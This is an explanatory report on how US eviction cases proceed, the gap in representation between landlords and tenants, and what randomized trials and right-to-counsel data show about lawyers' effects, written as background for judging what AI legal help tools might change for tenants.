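# AI Legal Help and Outcomes for Unrepresented People in Housing Disputes

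## How an eviction case works and where tenants without lawyers lose

An eviction case is a lawsuit in which a landlord asks a court for the return of a rented home. Landlords in the United States file about 3.6 million of them in an average year, mostly over unpaid rent (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025, *A Descriptive Analysis of Tenant Right to Counsel Law and Praxis 2017–2024*). Courts handle these cases quickly and in large numbers, and most tenants go through them without a lawyer. AI chatbots now offer these tenants something much like legal help, at little or no cost. Whether this help can change the outcome of a case depends first on where in the procedure tenants lose.

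### From notice to writ

For example, a tenant in Los Angeles might owe two months' rent to a landlord who has ignored a leaking ceiling. The case starts outside court, when the landlord gives the tenant a written notice to pay or leave within three days. Paying in time ends the matter, as a flow chart in the City of San Francisco's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction) Procedures* shows ("unlawful detainer" is California's name for an eviction lawsuit). Other states allow more time. Washington gives 14 days for unpaid rent, according to *From Policy to Practice* (von Geldern, 2026). The tenant has nothing to file yet, but should keep the notice and check it for procedural defects, which can become a defence later. *Most low-income tenants have no lawyer in eviction cases* (Smith, 2026) reports from Massachusetts that spotting these defects is among the first things a legal aid lawyer does.

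If the three days pass, the landlord files a complaint, which sets out the claim, and has someone deliver it to the tenant with a summons. How the papers are delivered, or "served," determines the deadline for the tenant's written response, called the answer. Under the rules in California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*, a tenant served in person has 10 court days to respond. If the server left the papers with someone else or posted them at the home, and also mailed a copy, the tenant has 10 calendar days from the mailing plus another 10 court days. In Washington, von Geldern explains, a landlord may serve the summons before filing anything with the court, so a tenant who searches the court's records finds no case but still has seven days to respond.

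The Los Angeles tenant has the most to do when filing the answer, a court form on which the tenant has to pick out the defences that apply. One possible defence is habitability, the argument that the tenant does not owe the full rent because the landlord left the home in bad condition. Filing costs $240 to $450 unless the tenant asks for a fee waiver, according to California Courts' *Before you start*. The tenant can also respond in other ways, such as by filing a demurrer to argue that the complaint is legally incomplete. A demurrer can force the landlord to start again, but few people without legal training would know to file one.

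A tenant who files nothing risks a default judgment, which the landlord wins because the tenant did not answer or did not appear, regardless of the merits. In California, the landlord may request one the day after the deadline to answer. If the landlord asks only for possession of the home and leaves any claim for money until later, a clerk can enter the judgment without a hearing. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a Los Angeles tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed an answer deadline in the fine print. No judge heard his defence, which may well have been a good one.

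A tenant can file a late answer until the landlord asks the court to enter the default. After that, the tenant must ask a judge to set the default aside. The Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles's packet *Unlawful Detainer* (2025) combines that request with a request to halt the eviction and a proposed answer. Judges refuse many such requests, according to Root and Rebound's *Service of the 3-Day Notice*.

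A tenant who does answer gets a trial date, usually two to three weeks later according to NLSLA (2022), a Los Angeles legal aid organization. Missing that date also loses the case. In the Boston court that Summers and Steil (2024) studied in *Pathways to Eviction*, a tenant could avoid default by coming to the first court date, even without filing a written answer. A tenant in Los Angeles who filed no written answer would lose the home. In Washington, courts usually appoint free lawyers for tenants who qualify at the first hearing, so a tenant who misses it loses the case and the chance to get a lawyer there.

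Tenants who appear in court rarely go straight to trial. Courts press the two sides to settle, and the tenant and the landlord's lawyer often negotiate in the hallway. That lawyer is usually a repeat player, someone who is often in the same court and knows its rules, people and usual bargains. Summers and Steil read the paper files of 933 Boston cases from 2013 to 2017 and traced how tenants came under a court order to leave. Agreements to move out accounted for 43 percent of these orders, default judgments for 34 percent, and trials for 6 percent. The other 17 percent followed when tenants broke the terms of a settlement that had let them stay on conditions. In total, 60 percent of the orders followed an agreement the tenant had signed. Boston is one court in a state with strong tenant protections, and defaults probably account for a larger share in places that require a written answer.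 Still, a tool that only helps people file an answer would not help tenants who lose by settling. Those tenants need to know what a court would likely order without a deal and whether they can afford the payments. A Massachusetts legal aid lawyer told Smith of tenants who had agreed to repayment plans larger than their income.

A tenant needs proof at trial. *Pleadings in a Pandemic* (Bernal, 2021) describes an Arizona tenant who withheld rent because her landlord would not fix the air conditioning in 110-degree heat. She could not prove she had given notice before withholding it, and she did not know how to draft a counterclaim. She lost the home and owed more than $2,000.

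If the landlord wins at any of these points, the court issues an eviction judgment, which gives the landlord the right to take the home back. It then issues a writ, which lets an officer remove the tenant. In California, the sheriff posts a notice giving the tenant at least five days to leave. By this stage, the tenant can do little except ask for a delay or try to undo the judgment.

### The representation gap

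*A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice* (Engstrom, Hagan and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete recent study of a single court. Stanford researchers produced it with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the country's largest trial court, analysing records of about 150,000 eviction filings and interviewing more than 100 court users. In 2023 nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, according to Stanford University's summary, *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. More than half of tenants filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Stanford Law School reports that landlords filed some 47,000 cases in the county that year, which implies roughly 15,000 defaults.

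More cases go unanswered than end in default because the landlord has to request a default judgment after the tenant misses the deadline. Some landlords presumably never do, since the tenant has paid or moved out. The figures also predate California's doubling of the time tenants have to answer, which was five business days in 2023 (LAist, *New California law gives tenants more time to respond to eviction notices*). Landlords and their lawyers called the Stanford study unfair and unrealistic (Daily Journal, *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices*), but its counts come from the court's own case data.

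The court already offered online help in these years, but it achieved little. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports from the study that the court ran three competing self-help websites and that court sites made up less than 0.3 percent of Google results for legal-help searches. Both sides used the court's online settlement platform in about 1 percent of eviction cases, and five cases settled there in two years.

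The usual national figure is that 4 percent of tenants and 83 percent of landlords have lawyers. Pollock repeats it in *Right to Counsel*, a chapter in a 2026 guide for housing advocates. It comes from *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023), a table from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC), which campaigns for free lawyers in civil cases. The table is a plain average of some forty local studies, so a single county counts as much as New York City. Many of the figures predate laws that now entitle tenants to a lawyer, and according to the table's notes, landlords outside cities may use lawyers less. For tenants in Los Angeles, the table gives 3 percent, from a 2019 report, while the court's 2023 data give 14 percent. The two counts probably do not measure the same thing, since the Stanford team found that the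 gap had widened between 2019 and 2023.

So the national average is a good guide to the rough size of the gap, but not to its exact value. Newer local figures are in line with it. Smith reports that 4.3 percent of tenants and 90 percent of landlords had lawyers in Massachusetts in 2024. BAHFA (2025), the San Francisco Bay Area's housing finance authority, reports 4 percent of tenants and 93 percent of landlords for San Mateo County. In San Francisco, where a right to counsel law promises tenants a free lawyer, the shares are 45 percent of tenants and 96 percent of landlords.

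Engstrom puts much of the blame on courts, with their "procedures built by lawyers for lawyers". An American tenant using a chatbot still has to get through those procedures. Some other countries send rent disputes to tribunals designed for people who represent themselves, such as New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal.

### Kinds of help, human and artificial

Legal information explains the rules, such as the deadline, the form to use and the address of the courthouse. Legal advice applies those rules to one person's facts and recommends a course of action. The law bars nonlawyers, including court clerks, from giving legal advice, and clerks who fear doing so limit what they say. The LAFLA packet provides legal information and warns readers that it offers only options and examples. In limited, or "unbundled," assistance, a lawyer handles part of a case, such as the answer or one day in court. In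 full representation, a lawyer acts for the tenant throughout the case and, according to Pollock, must do whatever best serves the tenant's goals, which may mean negotiating or finding rent assistance without going to trial.

AI help does not fit neatly into these categories. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will take a tenant's story and suggest what to write, drawing on its training and often a web search. This is close to advice, but no licensed person is responsible for it. Other chatbots draw their answers from pages that a legal aid group or court has checked. Those pages need rechecking, because they can go out of date. The California courts' guide for landlords gives tenants 10 court days to answer, while *Before you start*, on the same website, still gives five. The old number only makes most readers hurry, but a tenant who reads it on day seven may conclude that the case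 is already lost.

Form-filling tools turn a tenant's replies to plain-language questions into a court document. They can run on fixed rules, without AI. LAist's *Got an eviction notice?* describes one such tool in California. In a city with rent control for long-standing tenants over 65, the tool collects ages and years of residence and adds the relevant defence to the tenant's court answer, even if the tenant has never heard of it.

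The remaining tools serve the staff of courts and legal aid offices. Stanford and the Los Angeles court are developing one that checks requests for default judgment for legal errors before the court grants them. Unlike the others, it could protect a tenant who has taken no action in the case.

### Outcomes that can move apart

Studies of legal help measure success by different outcomes. Default judgments, eviction judgments and writs are the easiest to find in court data. Some researchers also look at how much the tenant owes at the end, how many days the tenant gains before moving, or whether the case stays visible on the tenant's record. Most people care most about whether the household is still in its home, but that is the hardest outcome to see. The Legal Services Corporation's *New eviction report reveals how local laws shape who stays housed* notes that court records rarely track how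 cases turn out for tenants.

These measures don't always match because a court order and a move are separate events. Summers and Steil found eviction judgments that let the tenant stay if they met certain conditions, and cases where the tenant agreed to leave but the court entered no eviction judgment.

| How the case ends | Default judgment? | Eviction judgment? | Tenant keeps the home? |
|---|---|---|---|
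| Tenant moves out, thinks the case is over, never answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenant signs an agreement to move out | No | Sometimes | No |
| Tenant signs a repayment plan backed by a judgment | No | Yes | Yes, while the payments last |
| Tenant pays and the landlord drops the case | No | No | Yes |
| Tenant leaves and the landlord drops the case | No | No | No |

The last two rows look identical in a court database. A self-help tool that moved tenants from the first row to the second would sharply reduce defaults without keeping anyone housed.

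Legal help could still be worth having when a tenant is certain to leave. Pollock notes that the court still has to settle whether the eviction goes on the record, whether the tenant owes a money judgment, and how long the tenant has to find somewhere else. Landlords screen applicants by their eviction records, and a filing alone can count against a tenant who won. Washington courts can order screening companies to leave a case out of their reports, so a tenant there may lose the home without the case appearing in later screenings.

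### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest study compares tenants who had help with tenants who did not. Pollock cites such a comparison from Cleveland, where 14 percent of tenants with lawyers received a writ, compared with 50 percent of those without. Part of that difference may come from the lawyers' work and part from which tenants get lawyers, who may be those who seek help early or whose cases looked strong to a legal aid office choosing among them. The same uncertainty applies to any count of how well chatbot users do in court.

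A randomized trial lets chance decide who is offered help, which, with enough people, makes the groups alike in everything else. Von Geldern, for example, sent postcards about the first hearing to a random selection of tenants and compared their attendance with that of tenants who got none. Many people ignore an offer, however, so trials usually report the effect of the offer, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered help, whether or not they used it, and everyone not offered it. Suppose half of those offered a lawyer accept, and 50 percent of everyone offered one end with an eviction judgment, against 60 percent of those not offered one. The effect of the offer is 10 percentage points. If the offer did nothing for people who turned it down, the lawyers lowered the eviction judgment rate by about 20 points among those who accepted.

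Researchers can't randomly assign a city's law to individual tenants, so they compare places before and after the law takes effect. Benfer and colleagues report that several studies of New York City's right to counsel compared neighbourhoods that already had the program with similar ones that did not. For example, if eviction judgments fell from 50 to 40 per 100 cases in the first group and from 50 to 46 in the second, the estimated effect would be 6 fewer judgments per 100 cases. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program, which would be wrong if, say, rent assistance reached only one of them. The design captures how landlords and judges respond to the law, which a trial inside one court can miss. But those responses can also make the results misleading. If landlords stop filing their weakest cases, the share of filed cases that end in judgment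 may rise even though fewer people lose their homes.

Trials of AI tools are also harder to interpret because a legal aid office can withhold a lawyer from the comparison group but can't stop those tenants from using a free chatbot. If many of them do, the trial measures how much better the new tool is than that chatbot, and a small difference could mean that both help or that neither does.

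## Randomized trials of lawyers for tenants

A free lawyer is the most thorough help a tenant can get, so the effect of having one gives a rough upper limit on how much a self-help tool could help each tenant who uses it. Five randomized trials of lawyers in American eviction cases have reported results. Lawyers sharply reduced eviction judgments in some trials and made no measurable difference in others. Much of the variation seems to come from how much help the comparison group got and whether the lawyers could find money to pay the overdue rent.

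### A lawyer compared with no lawyer

In 1993 and 1994, a legal aid project recruited low-income tenants waiting in line at New York City's Housing Court and randomly chose which of them to offer a free lawyer. In *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, Seron, Frankel and colleagues (2001) reported that 22 percent of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51 percent of tenants without. Tenants with lawyers also faced fewer eviction orders, and more of them got agreements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent.

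This 29-point gap compares tenants who had a lawyer with tenants who did not, so it is not the effect of the offer. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) summarizes the earlier trials alongside its own. It puts the effect of the offer in New York at 20 points, based on 133 tenants with an offer and 124 without. Presumably some tenants with an offer never got a lawyer. A 20-point drop is still large, and chance would rarely produce one in groups of this size.

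Most of the lawyers were volunteers from private firms, mentored by legal aid staff with an office in the courthouse. The court gave both groups' cases to the same judges, so differences between judges can't explain the result. Cases with lawyers took longer to reach judgment but did not need significantly more court appearances. They also involved fewer motions (formal requests to the judge), especially after judgment. Tenants often file these later motions to undo a judgment or delay a removal, so the drop may simply mean that fewer tenants had a judgment to fight.

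The trial has two main weaknesses apart from its age. Seron and colleagues published no table comparing the two groups at the start, as Caspi and Rafkin point out, so readers can't check whether random assignment made them similar. Every tenant in the trial had also already come to the courthouse, so we can learn little from it about tenants who lose by default because they never go.

### Full representation compared with limited assistance

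Two randomized trials near Boston tested whether tenants need a lawyer for the whole case or only for part of it. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports the one in a Housing Court, which hears only housing cases. The same researchers ran the other in a District Court, which hears many kinds of medium-sized claims. In both courts the first court date is formally the trial, but most cases settle, according to slides by Greiner and colleagues on the two studies.

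In the District Court, 76 tenants got an offer of full representation and 53 did not. The comparison group received instructional sessions and help with court forms, so they had more help than most people who face eviction alone. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) reports that about two-thirds of the tenants with the offer kept the legal right to their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Tenants with the offer also paid less in settlements. Caspi and Rafkin's summary gives a drop of 58 percentage points in judgments, which doesn't fit with those shares. A difference of roughly 30 points is the safer figure, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

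In the Housing Court, 85 occupants were offered full representation and 99 were offered a "lawyer for the day". Twelve percent of the cases followed a foreclosure, so some of the occupants were former owners. The lawyer for the day negotiated for the occupant in the hallway and in mediation on the court date, but did not file motions or speak in the courtroom. Everyone had also attended an instructional clinic or met with a lawyer. According to *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research center that supports randomized trials, lawyers spent an average of 1.7 hours per case in the lawyer-for-the-day group and 10.7 hours more than that in the full representation group. The two groups were about equally likely to keep the right to their homes.

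Greiner and colleagues also found no significant difference in money owed or burden on the court, and warned readers against making too much or too little of the result. The warning is reasonable because, by a rough calculation, groups of this size leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The trial makes an effect as large as the District Court's unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. More than three-quarters of those offered full representation used it, so low take-up of the full service is not the main reason for the null result. In the limited group, 56 percent used the lawyer for the day.

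The two trials' results may differ so much partly because the trials made different comparisons. The District Court trial compared a lawyer with a class and some forms. The Housing Court trial compared a lawyer with a shorter visit from a lawyer, at the moment when most cases there settle. If a lawyer helps mainly during that negotiation, the limited group already had most of that help. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the others because it follows from the design.

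The court itself may also have left less for a lawyer to change. A housing specialist employed by the court ran the mediation sessions, answered both sides' questions, looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule, so a tenant without a lawyer could learn what the court would likely order. Judges also pressed both sides to settle. But New York's Housing Court is a specialist court too, and lawyers made a large difference there when the comparison group had none, so a specialist court alone is not enough to remove the effect of having a lawyer.

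J-PAL's summary also mentions the lawyers' style as a possible factor. The Housing Court lawyers used their extra hours for research, client meetings, inspections and talks with the other side. They avoided motions that would delay the case and did not ask for juries. The District Court lawyers were more confrontational. A jury demand makes a case slower and more expensive for the landlord, which gives the landlord a reason to offer better terms. The researchers could not test the effect of style because the courts and clients also differed. The District Court program sought out particular tenants, while tenants in the Housing Court program mostly came by word of mouth. Targeted recruitment may have brought in more people whose cases a lawyer could improve.

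Neither trial shows that limited assistance works, because both compared it with more extensive help and neither had a group without legal help. In the Housing Court, the lawyer for the day may have helped tenants as much as full representation did, or neither may have helped much.

### Lawyers with and without rent money

Caspi and Rafkin's own trial, the largest and most recent, was run in Memphis, Tennessee, with The Works, a housing nonprofit. In the surrounding county, 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants have lawyers in eviction cases. State law favours landlords. Any amount of unpaid rent can lead to eviction, and tenants can use a landlord's failure to make repairs as a defence only if they gave notice of the problem before withholding rent.

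The Works mailed postcards to every address with an eviction filing and emailed people who had applied for rent aid. Tenants applied online in under ten minutes. They could enter the lottery if they had a case on file, a court date far enough away for a lawyer to help, and no lawyer from the county's rent aid program. Of the 1,140 tenants in the main comparison, 307 got an offer of full representation. The other 833 got only an email with basic facts about their rights and how to look up their court date, so the trial comes close to comparing having a lawyer with getting no help.

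Two of the lawyers worked for The Works full time. The other fourteen had day jobs in fields such as estate law and personal injury, and took eviction cases after brief training. The Works paid them a discounted rate of $325 a case. Their first instruction was to ask for a continuance, which postpones the hearing.

Within 180 days of filing, 61.0 percent of tenants who were not offered a lawyer had an eviction judgment. The offer lowered that rate by 13.9 points. It raised the share of tenants with a program lawyer by only 61 points, so Caspi and Rafkin estimate that having a lawyer lowered the judgment rate by 22.5 points among tenants who took one because of the offer. Lawyers also reduced the average amount owed in judgments by $1,196, from $2,311. With a lawyer, the share of cases that the landlord dropped or the court dismissed rose 17.4 points, from 32 percent.

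The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Memphis tenant rep pilot keeps more than 1/3 of tenants in homes* (2025) reports that 127 of 337 tenants with lawyers had their cases dismissed or dropped. But about a third of tenants who weren't offered a lawyer got the same result. The coalition also credits the program with a 79 percent cut in writs. Caspi and Rafkin's estimate for the whole trial is smaller, a drop of 20 percentage points from 38 percent, or about half.

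For the first ten months of the trial, the lawyers could draw on a pandemic program worth about $100 million that paid tenants' overdue rent, usually plus at least a month of future rent. The average payment was about $4,000, Rafkin said in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of Proof Over Precedent, a Harvard Law School podcast that Greiner hosts. When the payments stopped at the end of 2022, halfway through the trial, most of the lawyers' effect disappeared.

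| | With rent aid (March–December 2022) | Without rent aid (January–November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with and without the offer | 162 and 512 | 145 and 321 |
| Judgment within 180 days, no offer | 57.0% | 67.2% |
| Effect of the offer on that rate | −21.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Effect of having a lawyer, 180 days | −36.6 points (standard error 6.9) | −8.0 points (standard error 6.9) |
| Effect of having a lawyer, 30 days | −39.0 points (6.3) | −18.6 points (7.2) |
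| Effect of having a lawyer on writs, 180 days | −36.6 points (6.4) | −0.9 points (7.1) |

A standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. After rent aid ended, the true effect of a lawyer on judgments at 180 days could therefore have been anything from about 22 points fewer to 6 points more, so the trial did not establish that lawyers achieve nothing without rent money. But the effect differed by 28.7 points between the two periods, with a standard error of 9.7, which is enough to establish that lawyers achieved less after the aid ended.

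Lawyers still delayed judgments in the second period. Caspi and Rafkin estimate that tenants gained about 21 days before a judgment, although they assigned 180 days to every tenant without one.

Caspi gave newer figures in the 2026 podcast, when the study was still a working paper. In the months with rent aid, 63 percent of tenants without the offer had a judgment within 180 days, compared with 20 percent of those with a lawyer. The offer lowered that rate by 24 percentage points. For the later months, Caspi again described a delay at 30 days and no detectable difference at 180 days.

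### Whether rent money was the cause

The lottery randomized offers of a lawyer, but not rent money or the date the aid ended, so some other change in January 2023 could have made the effect fall sharply. Caspi and Rafkin therefore tested the rent money explanation in several ways. On December 21, 2022, nine months after the lottery began but before the aid ran out, they had registered a plan to compare the two periods, so they chose the comparison before they saw the effect fall.

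They matched the tenants to the aid program's payment records and found that the offer of a lawyer raised the share who received aid by 24 percentage points. Then they estimated how much of the lawyers' effect remained after accounting for that money. In this version of the analysis, the offer reduced judgments by about 21 points while aid was available and about 4 points afterwards, a gap of 17. If the aid explains the gap, adjusting for whether tenants received it should shrink the 21 points towards 4. A simple adjustment for receiving aid reduced the effect to 14 points. Allowing for the month of application and how quickly the money came reduced it to 9, which accounts for 72 percent of the gap. Rafkin gave a lower figure, about 50 percent, in the 2026 podcast.

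This method can mislead if tenants who got aid differed from the rest in other ways, and they probably did. The application required leases and records of unpaid rent, often from the landlord. Rafkin said that in his other research, tenants on good terms with their landlords were more likely to apply and get paid. Those landlords may also have been more willing to drop a case without payment, so some of the apparent effect of the money could be due to having a cooperative landlord.

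To get around this, Caspi and Rafkin used week-to-week variation in how busy the aid office was. A tenant who applied in a busy week was less likely to get aid, for reasons unrelated to the landlord. Using only that variation, they estimated that about 10 points of the offer's effect remained after accounting for aid. But the standard error was 8.7, so the result is compatible with aid explaining almost any share of the effect.

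The checks for other changes are more reassuring. Lawyers caused about as many continuances after the aid ended as before, so they had not stopped trying. The Works' own staff handled a larger share of cases in the later period, and if anything they did better than the recruits. Reweighting the later applicants to resemble the earlier ones did not eliminate the difference either. Rent money probably explains at least half of the difference, and Caspi and Rafkin found no good alternative explanation for the rest.

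The money might not have worked without lawyers. Caspi and Rafkin cite two studies in which rent aid alone had small effects on evictions. In Memphis, lawyers could speed up payment through the court and offer the landlord the money in return for dropping the case. A continuance kept the case open until the money came, so on this account the lawyer, the delay and the money all contributed.

A small group in the trial might have shown whether someone without a law degree could do the lawyer's part. The Works offered about 200 tenants who had lost the first lottery a counsellor, either a social worker or a law student, who coached them but did not go to court or contact the landlord. Caspi said in the podcast that this was not enough, but cautioned against reading too much into it. The result is weak evidence because, according to the paper, most of these tenants heard from a counsellor long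 after their case was over, when no advice could have changed the outcome. The trial therefore leaves open whether timely coaching, the closest thing in it to what a chatbot offers, would work.

The Works helped pay for the research, and Rafkin's partner ran its rent aid work for part of the trial. These ties are less worrying than they would be in a study based on the program's own files, because the researchers kept full control over what they published and the main outcomes come from court records.

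### Judgments and homes

Caspi and Rafkin also surveyed tenants four to six months after they applied, to find out who had stayed in their homes. Among those who replied, lawyers reduced formal evictions by 28 percentage points but had no detectable effect on whether tenants moved. The estimated effect on moving was 0.3 percentage points, against a baseline of 55 percent.

The survey is weak evidence, though. Only 439 people answered, about 39 percent of those contacted, and tenants with a judgment were harder to reach. The standard error for the effect on moving was 8 percentage points, so the survey can't rule out a drop or a rise of 16 points. Lawyers also had no clear effect on informal evictions, where a tenant leaves under pressure without a judgment, so there is no sign that they merely replaced formal evictions with informal ones.

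The survey answers suggest that eviction judgments and moves often don't coincide. About a third of tenants with an eviction judgment had not moved when they answered the survey. Among those who reported neither a formal nor an informal eviction, about a third had moved.

### What tenants would accept instead of a lawyer

Tenants may also value a lawyer for reasons that court records don't capture. To measure this, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants in 2023, after rent aid had ended, to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash up to $1,000. A few applicants received what they chose, which gave all of them a reason to answer honestly. About 42 percent preferred the lawyer even to $1,000, although applicants' average income was about $1,400 a month. If everyone in that 42 percent would have accepted $1,050, applicants valued the lawyer at $691 on average, compared with the $250 to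 $325 per case that The Works was paying.

People who had misunderstood the question might give answers like these, so the same applicants also chose between cash and an iPad. They valued the iPad at $108 on average, which suggests they were not simply refusing cash. Many overestimated how much a lawyer would help. On average, applicants thought tenants with lawyers would have a judgment rate 22 percentage points lower than tenants without, when the actual gap at that stage was about 2 points. After Caspi and Rafkin adjusted for these mistaken beliefs and for careless answers, the value applicants placed on a lawyer was still above $600.

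When researchers asked applicants what a lawyer would do for them, 63 percent chose reducing stress, 56 percent chose negotiating with the landlord, and only 39 percent chose beating the landlord in court. One tenant, who used a wheelchair, told the researchers he had known he would lose his home because the new owners had raised the rent. His case would count as a failure in a study of judgments, but the delays his lawyer won gave him time to find an accessible apartment and avoid homelessness. He would have taken the lawyer over $1,000.

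Applicants who showed more trust in a lawyer also tended to value having one more. In a game with real money, applicants could pass any part of $100 to a lawyer from The Works, who would receive triple that amount and could return any amount. Caspi and Rafkin predict that an applicant who passed nothing would value a lawyer at less than $500, and one who passed everything at more than $700. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that tenants partly wanted a person they could trust. They might value a chatbot less, even if it gave the same advice.

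Caspi and Rafkin calculate that each public dollar spent on lawyers without rent aid gave tenants 30 cents of benefit, counting only the expected effect on their earnings. The figure rises to $2.70 when they use the tenants' own valuations. Both figures leave out losses to landlords and any rise in rents that might follow if a whole city provided lawyers.

### Less informative trials in California and New Mexico

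California tested free lawyers for tenants in 2014 and 2015 as part of the Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act, a state program that pays for legal help. The trial had 249 tenants in the treatment group and 134 in the comparison group, more than the New York and Massachusetts trials. The state's evaluators found that courts ordered tenants in the two groups to give up their homes at almost the same rate. Caspi and Rafkin, who reviewed two official reports on the trial, estimated the difference at one percentage point in the landlord's favour.

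This is at best weak evidence that lawyers don't help. The evaluators dropped 31 tenants who had an offer but did not get a lawyer, and 10 who had no offer but found a lawyer anyway, which undoes much of the benefit of the lottery. For example, if tenants who were about to move out did not bother with the lawyer, the evaluators dropped those cases from the treatment group but kept similar ones in the comparison group. The reports also gave no standard errors, and they give conflicting accounts of whether lawyers in Los Angeles first screened out weak cases. In one of the reports, the state's Judicial Council nonetheless concluded that the lawyers had helped tenants avoid eviction. Caspi and Rafkin found that claim hard to assess, since the trial's numbers don't show it.

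In Albuquerque, New Mexico, each of three judges heard about twenty eviction cases in two hours, and almost all ended in a judgment for the landlord. A pilot there planned to assign tenants at random to a written brochure about their rights, brief advice from a lawyer, or full representation. None of the other trials compared all three, so the pilot was better designed to show which kind of help matters. According to J-PAL's *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court*, it would measure differences in case outcomes, among other things.

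But the pilot was too small to show such differences. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (2020), an entry in the American Economic Association's list of trials, gives a target of 50 tenants, or about 17 in each group. To prepare for a larger trial, the pilot's main outcomes were how many people the researchers could recruit and how many surveys those people completed. The entry marks the pilot as completed in 2021 but listed no results when the researchers last updated it, in January 2026.

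### Which parts of a lawyer's work change outcomes

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison and the setting, as the estimates for the offer of a lawyer show.

| Trial | Help for the comparison group | Change in judgments or loss of possession |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | −20 points |
| Massachusetts District Court | Classes and help with forms | About −30 points |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | Clinic and a lawyer for the day | No significant difference |
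| California | None | No clear difference, weak analysis |
| Memphis, with rent aid | An email | −21 points |
| Memphis, without rent aid | An email | −5.5 points, not significant |

Rent aid is the best-supported explanation for a large effect, but it can't be the only one. Rafkin noted in the podcast that lawyers in the New York trial could also get emergency rent money for their clients. Across the studies that he and Caspi compared, which include citywide programs, the availability of rent aid explained a little over half of the variation in results. This is suggestive at best, because the studies are few and differ in many other ways. In the District Court study, the researchers pointed to hard bargaining and litigation instead.

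Getting rent aid requires finding the program and collecting the documents, which a self-help tool could plausibly help with. It also requires persuading the landlord that the money is coming and is worth waiting for. The landlord may believe a lawyer more readily than a tenant, especially if the tenant has already missed promised payments. If the fund has closed, neither a lawyer nor a tool can get money from it.

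Delaying a judgment seems to require less legal help. In Memphis, lawyers postponed judgments with and without rent aid, mostly by asking for continuances, and the recruits could do this after brief training. Caspi suggested in the podcast that limited help with the request might be a more efficient way to get the same delay. A form-filling tool could draft the request in minutes, but no trial has tested whether judges grant continuances as readily when tenants ask alone.

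How much a lawyer can help depends partly on the defences the law gives tenants. A Memphis lawyer had few to raise, while Massachusetts gives tenants more, including protection against retaliation for reporting bad conditions. Greiner argued that stronger defences could partly replace rent aid, because they would also give lawyers something to bargain with. The same AI tool could therefore help a tenant much more in one state than in another, even if its advice were equally accurate in both.

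Long hours and specialist experience seem to matter less than expected. Ten more hours of a lawyer's time made no clear difference in the Housing Court, and the Memphis recruits did not do significantly worse than the full-time eviction lawyers at preventing judgments. These results suggest that a few standard steps at the right time may account for much of the benefit, which is encouraging for simple tools. But even the shortest service in these trials that might have matched full representation put a lawyer in the room with the landlord's side. None of the trials can separate the effect of the lawyer's presence from the effect of the lawyer's knowledge, and a chatbot could provide only the knowledge to a tenant who goes to court alone.

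## Court data from cities that gave tenants a right to a lawyer

The randomized trials offered lawyers to a few hundred tenants at most. A right to counsel covers a whole city, so its results also reflect overloaded lawyers, judges who get used to tenants having lawyers, and landlords who adjust. New York City passed the first such law in 2017, and most of the evidence comes from there. Tenants who gained a lawyer were much less likely to receive an eviction judgment. But more than half of eligible tenants now go without full representation, and tenants may have paid part of the program's cost through higher rent.

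### What a staggered rollout can measure

New York piloted its program in 10 of its 180 zip codes in 2016 and had extended it to 25 by the end of 2019. Tenants in those zip codes with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line qualified for full representation. Researchers used the zip codes that did not yet have the program as a comparison group.

Cassidy and Currie (2022) made this comparison in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, using 727,692 eviction cases filed between January 2016 and June 2019. When the program reached a zip code, the share of tenants with a lawyer rose by 12.4 percentage points and the share of cases with an eviction judgment fell by 4.0 points. If the program worked only by giving more tenants lawyers, the chance of an eviction judgment fell by about 32 points for tenants who gained a lawyer (4.0 divided by 12.4).

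That estimate could be biased because the city chose zip codes with high need, and evictions there might have been falling faster anyway. Cassidy and Currie therefore also looked only at cases filed within ten months of the program's arrival. They found that judgments dropped abruptly when the program arrived, which a gradual trend wouldn't explain.

Landlords might also have stopped filing weak cases once tenants had lawyers. Cassidy and Currie compared 53 characteristics of the cases, buildings and neighbourhoods, and found a significant change in only one, which is no more than chance would produce.

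The program may also have helped tenants who never got a lawyer, for example by making judges more careful with everyone. The 4.0 points would then include that help, and the division would overstate the lawyers' effect.

The court's records may also undercount lawyers, since court officials told Cassidy and Currie that some tenants got one after staff had recorded them as having none. In the worst case, the records miss 45 percent of lawyers, which would mean the program raised representation by 22.5 points and the effect per tenant was about 18 points instead of 32. The 4.0-point drop across all cases would stay the same, so it is the safer figure for what the program achieved.

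### What lawyers changed in New York

| Outcome | Effect of gaining a lawyer | Effect across all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction judgment | −32.1 points | −4.0 points |
| Warrant issued (New York's name for a writ) | −32.3 points | −4.0 points |
| Eviction carried out by a city marshal | −8.4 points | −1.0 point |

Gaining a lawyer also cut the average money judgment by $877; the average in 2016 cases with some court activity was $1,277. All of these effects are statistically significant in the full sample. The study's published version, *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* (2023), reaches the same conclusions. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) cites a 32-point drop in eviction orders from the study.

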